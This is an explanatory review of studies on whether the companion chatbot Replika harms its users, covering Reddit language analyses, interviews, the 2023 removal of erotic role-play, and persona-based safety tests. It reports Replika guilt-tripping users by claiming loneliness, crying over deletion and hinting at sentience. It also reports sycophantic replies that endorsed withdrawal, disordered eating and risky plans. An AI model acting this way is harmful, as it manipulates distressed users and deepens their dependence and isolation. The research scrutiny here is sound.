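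The researchers collected posts made in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025 and found 3,451 users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep." They used the date of each user's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the start date, then gathered everything the user posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

They did the same for three comparison groups. The first group posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the second posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant. The third posted in forums about films and cute animals and had not posted about AI assistants. Its members had no natural start date, so the researchers assigned them dates with the same spread as the Replika users' dates.

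**Matching** was meant to make the groups comparable. The researchers used each person's earlier posts to measure how active they were on Reddit, which words they used, and how often they seemed to express loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. A statistical model used these traits to estimate the probability that each person would be a Replika user, called a propensity score. The researchers sorted people into 100 bands by score and compared Replika users only with others in the same band. They excluded bands with too few members and people with extreme scores.

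Matching left 1,984 Replika users, so the results omit many of the users who were least like anyone in the comparison groups. Before matching, the groups differed by up to 0.42 standard deviations on any one trait. Afterward, the largest difference was 0.23, just under the researchers' limit of 0.25.

**Difference-in-differences** adjusts for remaining differences between the groups. Suppose that 2.0% of Replika users' posts expressed suicidal thoughts in the year before the start date and 2.9% in the year after, while the comparison group went from 2.0% to 2.1%. The Replika users' share rose by 0.9 percentage points and the comparison group's by 0.1, so the estimated effect is 0.8 points. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, and comparing changes removes any fixed difference between them. The method works only if both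 groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption.

### Large percentages and small estimates

The researchers reported their results in both ways.

| Language about | Replika users compared with matched groups | Difference-in-differences estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 28% to 52% higher | 0.61 to 1.39 |
| Loneliness | 63% to 106% higher | 0.44 to 0.58 |

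Both columns can be true, even though they look inconsistent, because a large relative increase in something rare can be a small absolute increase. In the made-up example above, the Replika users' final share of 2.9% is 38% higher than the other group's 2.1%, but only 0.8 percentage points higher. The paper marks both columns with a percent sign, but the estimates on the right make most sense as percentage points, because the researchers were measuring shares of posts.

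The paper also reports a "mean difference" for each group, which appears to be the proportional change from the year before to the year after. For loneliness, this figure is 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the other groups. If that reading is right, Replika users wrote about loneliness about as often as before, and the large gap arose because the other groups wrote about it less. The numbers roughly fit this reading, since a 3% rise compared with a 47% fall gives a gap of 94%, close to the 106% reported for that group. For suicidal thoughts, the figure is 0.12 for Replika users and between −0.10 and −0.19 for the others, so the gap came from both a rise among Replika users and a fall in the other groups.

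Matching itself could produce such a fall. A film fan who writes as much about loneliness as a typical Replika user may be having an unusually bad year and will probably write less about it the next year, while the Replika user may just be having a normal year. A gap would then open between them even if Replika had no effect.

In the difference-in-differences analysis, language about depression rose among Replika users relative to all three groups. Language about anxiety rose relative to two of them, but in the simpler comparison it was 20% lower than among voice-assistant users. Replika users also came to use more words about other people and, compared with two of the groups, more words about grief. The researchers suggest that the grief language could mean people were processing difficult emotions, but they treat the loneliness language as a warning sign. Counting words can't show whether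 someone who writes about a painful feeling is getting better or worse.

### Did Replika cause the change?

The biggest problem is the start date, which is a person's first post in a Replika forum rather than their first conversation with Replika. Someone might use the app happily for a year and join the forum only when something goes wrong, so the "before" period would already include chatbot use. Others may have downloaded Replika and joined the forum in the same week because a relationship had just ended. Matching people on a year of earlier posts would not account for such a recent breakup.

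Joining the forum also changes what people write about. By definition, Replika users had posted nothing in these forums before the start date, and afterward they took part in discussions where companionship and loneliness are common topics. The researchers analyzed people's entire Reddit history and don't mention excluding posts from the Replika forums. Someone who wrote there that the app had helped with their loneliness might therefore count as expressing more loneliness.

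The study period also includes Luka's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, which distressed many users. For some people in the study, the results may reflect losing a feature they relied on rather than using the app. Difference-in-differences can't correct for this, because the removal did not affect the comparison groups. The paper reports no separate results for people who joined after the removal.

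The researchers' method of identifying suicidal language is another difficulty. They used classifiers, programs trained on posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people. In tests, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time, but that accuracy can still produce many false alarms when suicidal posts are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts express suicidal thoughts, and that a classifier correctly labels 90% of the posts that do and 90% of those that don't. It would flag 90 of the 100 suicidal posts, but also 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged posts, or about 8%, would express suicidal thoughts.

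False alarms would mostly cancel out if they were equally common in every group and year, but they may not be. A classifier could misclassify a post mourning a chatbot's changed personality as one about despair. In the example, if the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 11%, the share of flagged posts would rise by about one percentage point even if suicidal thoughts had not increased. Yuan and colleagues' estimates are about that size.

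The researchers checked the parallel trends assumption by looking at graphs of the groups' language before the start date, and saw no systematic divergence. This check is reasonable, but it can't show that the groups would have stayed parallel afterward. The researchers write that their study "cannot establish a *true causality*," since life events or offline social changes might explain the results. They also warn that people who post about Replika are probably more involved with it than most users, and that the findings may not apply to other chatbots.

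That last point may partly explain the disagreement with the trials. People who write about "my Replika" on Reddit are probably more attached to it than people paid by researchers to chat with it for 10 minutes a day. Replika could harm some of its most devoted users while having little effect on the average person who tries it, and neither trial was designed to detect that.

### What the interviews add

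Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used companion chatbots, 11 of whom listed Replika among their apps. Many liked the chatbots for the same reasons as users in earlier studies. One man rehearsed a conversation with a friend by having a chatbot play someone like her, and said this helped him organize his thoughts.

As the relationships deepened, the problems became more serious. Some users felt hurt or misunderstood when they confided something important and received a generic answer. A chatbot advised one man to reach out to other people when he had nobody to reach out to. Another man's family and friends complained that he spent too much time with chatbots.

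One young woman said Replika had taught her to think before making decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human relationships first, but usually ended up alone in bed, chatting with the app.

Her account shows one way a chatbot could comfort someone and still leave her more isolated. The researchers use such stories to help explain the rise in lonely language on Reddit, but the interviews can't confirm that explanation. The researchers recruited the 18 interviewees separately, years after some of the Reddit posts, and did not link what they said to any change in their loneliness over time.

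## How might Replika harm its users?

Researchers have studied three ways Replika might harm people. Users can come to depend on it emotionally, Luka can suddenly change a companion they are attached to, and the chatbot can reply dangerously to someone in distress.

### Emotional dependence

Users are emotionally dependent on Replika when they keep relying on it for emotional stability even though this causes distress or harm. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues borrowed the term from research on couples, where it describes people who stay attached to a partner who makes them unhappy. They searched the main Replika forum on Reddit for posts containing words related to mental health, such as "lonely," "therapist" and "suicidal." After discarding irrelevant results, they kept 582 posts by 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Negative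 experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts describing both.

Some users felt strongly responsible for the chatbot. Replika often told people that it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty about not talking to it enough and imagined it waiting by the phone. Another reported that their Replika "began to cry" when they said they planned to delete it. They deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. A third thought their own negativity had made their Replika depressed, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend.

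Some users who depended on Replika worried about its feelings, which people who play a game too much don't usually do. Laestadius and colleagues therefore argue that this dependence looks more like an unhealthy relationship than like ordinary technology addiction. Replika encouraged it by describing itself as "real" and "alive" and by giving answers such as "I might be" when users asked whether it was sentient. But some users also liked feeling needed, so a less demanding chatbot might comfort them less.

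The post counts can't show that harm is more common than benefit. The search terms favored people with mental health problems, and someone who had just enjoyed a conversation would rarely have used those terms. The 500 usernames came from a forum with 36,800 members, while the app had more than 10 million users by 2022. The researchers inferred dependence from what people wrote, mostly in single posts, rather than measuring it with a questionnaire or following anyone over time.

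Replika may also attract people who are already distressed. Lonely users in these posts generally said they had been lonely before downloading it, and several suicidal users said it had helped them. This could explain why so many people on the forum were unhappy, but not why some felt guilty about neglecting their chatbot, since that guilt could only have started after they began using it. The posts are good evidence that some users become dependent in this way, but they give almost no indication of how many. The Stanford survey's single mention of dependence doesn't help estimate the number, because the researchers don't describe any question about it.

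### The removal of erotic role-play

Users in these posts were also distressed when Luka changed the app, especially when it moved many free features into the paid subscription in late 2020, and a bigger upheaval followed in 2023.

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and, without advance notice, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that used to reply to sexual messages with sexual messages of their own now said "let's change the subject."

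The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* quotes the researcher Areli Rocha, who says users mourned what felt like "a change in personality and a loss." Some called their chatbots "lobotomized," and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 go back to the earlier version.

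In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) tried to measure users' reaction to the update. To gauge attachment, they first surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, below a pet (75) but above a favorite game character (55). Both samples came from online communities of Replika users, so they probably overstate how attached the average user is.

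The researchers then collected all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They used language models to sort the posts by tone and emotion, and a word list to find mentions of mental health problems.

| | January 1 to February 2 | February 3 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
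| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by four points around another Replika update in June 2023. So neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates can explain the increase.

To check for mourning, two of the researchers read 100 posts the model had labeled sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in Replika, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether.

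### Did the update worsen mental health?

The removal almost certainly upset people, since the tone changed abruptly and many users named the update as the reason. The evidence that it worsened their mental health is weaker. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems grew fivefold, but from only four posts, and the researchers used 2022 and the June update as comparisons only for tone. They also counted posts rather than people. A crisis brings in distressed users who might not otherwise have posted, so the share of distressed posts can rise faster than distress among users.

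The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects and found 32 in which the writer blamed changes in Replika for their struggles. The word list matched only 67 posts, so the 100 can't all have come from it, and the main text doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. The data end in February, so they can't show whether people recovered or whether getting the old version back helped.

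De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is correlational. For causal evidence, they ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Participants imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and rejecting. Average mourning was 8 out of 100 when nothing changed and 51 when the companion turned cold. It was 39 when the companion turned cold but the company let users go back to the original.

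Random assignment means that the imagined coldness caused the difference in answers. But people often misjudge how they would feel, and the experiment measured expected mourning, not depression or any other symptom. It therefore does not establish the paper's claim that app changes can worsen mental health.

The update hurt some users because it took away something they valued. Even if it caused lasting harm, this would not show that using Replika is harmful in itself. The risk is becoming attached to a companion that a company can change overnight, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting children.

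In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models and limits on use. They rated Replika's removal of erotic role-play as high-risk on three of their four criteria, because it took away something that sustained relationships, came without adequate notice and offered users no help with the transition. The fourth criterion was whether a change directly affected an especially vulnerable group, such as children.

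For 19 of the events, they analyzed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They don't list the 19 events or give a separate estimate for Replika. On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% when a disruption began. For example, if 2% of posts had expressed such thoughts before, about 2.2% would have afterward. The 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, so the average effect could be zero.

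The increase was larger after changes that removed or restricted something central to the relationship, as Replika's did. The factor by which the odds rose was about 1.46 times as large as after other changes (interval 1.10 to 1.91). This suggests that the kind of change matters, but it is based on few events. Except for shutdowns and other complete losses of access, the researchers included only disruptions with a documented negative reaction, which made them more likely to find distress. They also used the same kind of classifiers that Yuan and colleagues used to find more suicidal language among Replika users, so false alarms could affect both results.

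### Unsafe replies

Some of the forum posts Laestadius and colleagues read included screenshots of Replika encouraging suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or violence. Some users found these replies funny. Others had turned to Replika in a crisis, with nobody else to talk to, and said it made them feel worse. These screenshots, like those 404 Media found, can't show how common such replies are. Two later studies tested the app directly.

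*Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) describes a study in which eight people who worked in mental health or social care tried Replika and the therapy chatbot Wysa in the summer of 2023. They included trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists and crisis line volunteers. Each played a client like those they met at work, such as someone facing domestic violence or having suicidal thoughts, usually for 10 to 15 minutes on each app.

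Replika and Wysa both eventually recognized a crisis, but the professionals said they had to describe it very directly first. Replika answered one statement about feeling suicidal with "you are important XOXO." When a participant played a victim of abuse, it suggested sending selfies. The professionals also worried that Replika's humanlike style and lack of limits on use would make people dependent. Seven of the professionals completed a questionnaire about trust, on which Replika averaged 38.9 and Wysa 42.7. The difference was not significant, but with seven people only a very large difference would have been.

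None of the eight professionals saw Replika encourage self-harm. Moylan and Doherty suggest that the conversations may have been too short, because Replika adapts to a user's language over time. They also acknowledge that fear of losing work to AI may have influenced the judgments of the professionals, who averaged less than two years' experience. Still, the professionals were well placed to notice a missed warning sign, and real clients might be less direct than people playing clients.

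In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika with simulated users instead of human testers. They wrote nine characters with the help of AI and had a clinical psychologist review them. Eight of the characters had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an "incel," a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the characters in conversations with paid Replika accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. After some small talk, it steered the conversations into 25 high-risk scenarios.

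The researchers collected 1,674 of Replika's replies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled 15.2% of them as harmful. The rate varied greatly by scenario.

| Simulated user | Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Four scenarios about eating and body image | 43.8% to 62.5% |
| Post-traumatic stress | Substance use | 56.2% |
| All nine | Risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression | Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
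| Depression | Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression | Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety | Four scenarios about worry | 0% |

Replika's usual problem was that it agreed too readily, though it was rarely hostile. About 91% of its replies supported or echoed what a character had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a limit. When a character planned to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. Replika told one depressed character who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Users often praise Replika for not judging them, but this is dangerous when someone describes a harmful plan.

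Juneja and Lomidze checked 250 of GPT-5's safety labels by hand and agreed with 86.8% of them. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because if about 15% of replies were harmful, a program that labeled every reply as safe would be right about 85% of the time. The two researchers are also not clinicians. The paper's overall rate of harmful replies, 15.2%, is slightly uncertain too, because its breakdown by character adds up to 14.2%.

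More importantly, both figures depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so they don't measure a real user's chance of getting a harmful reply. A test with more anxious characters and fewer with eating disorders would have produced lower figures. Judging by the percentages, each scenario about a particular condition also involved only about 32 replies, or roughly one conversation with the man and one with the woman. The 0% for active suicidal thoughts is therefore encouraging but far from proof of safety.

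Simulated users also behave differently from patients. The researchers chose Gemini partly because it would stay in character without safety interruptions, and a second program prompted it to stick to the scenario. A real person might change course after a kind reply, or might be more vulnerable than any simulated character. The romantic setting may matter too, since many people don't use Replika for romance. Character.AI, another companion app, also gave harmful replies in the same test, at a rate of 35.7%.

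Kuyda told Rödder that Replika has safety filters and that she knew of no suicide linked to it. The absence of harmful replies about active suicidal thoughts may be due to filters that catch explicit statements. Such filters would do less for someone who only hints at suicide, as the professionals found in 2023, or who is at risk from an eating disorder or heavy drinking. Kuyda's not knowing of a suicide linked to Replika is weak evidence that none has occurred, because Luka would learn of one only if somebody connected it to the app and told the company. These studies don't document one either, but they weren't designed to find one.
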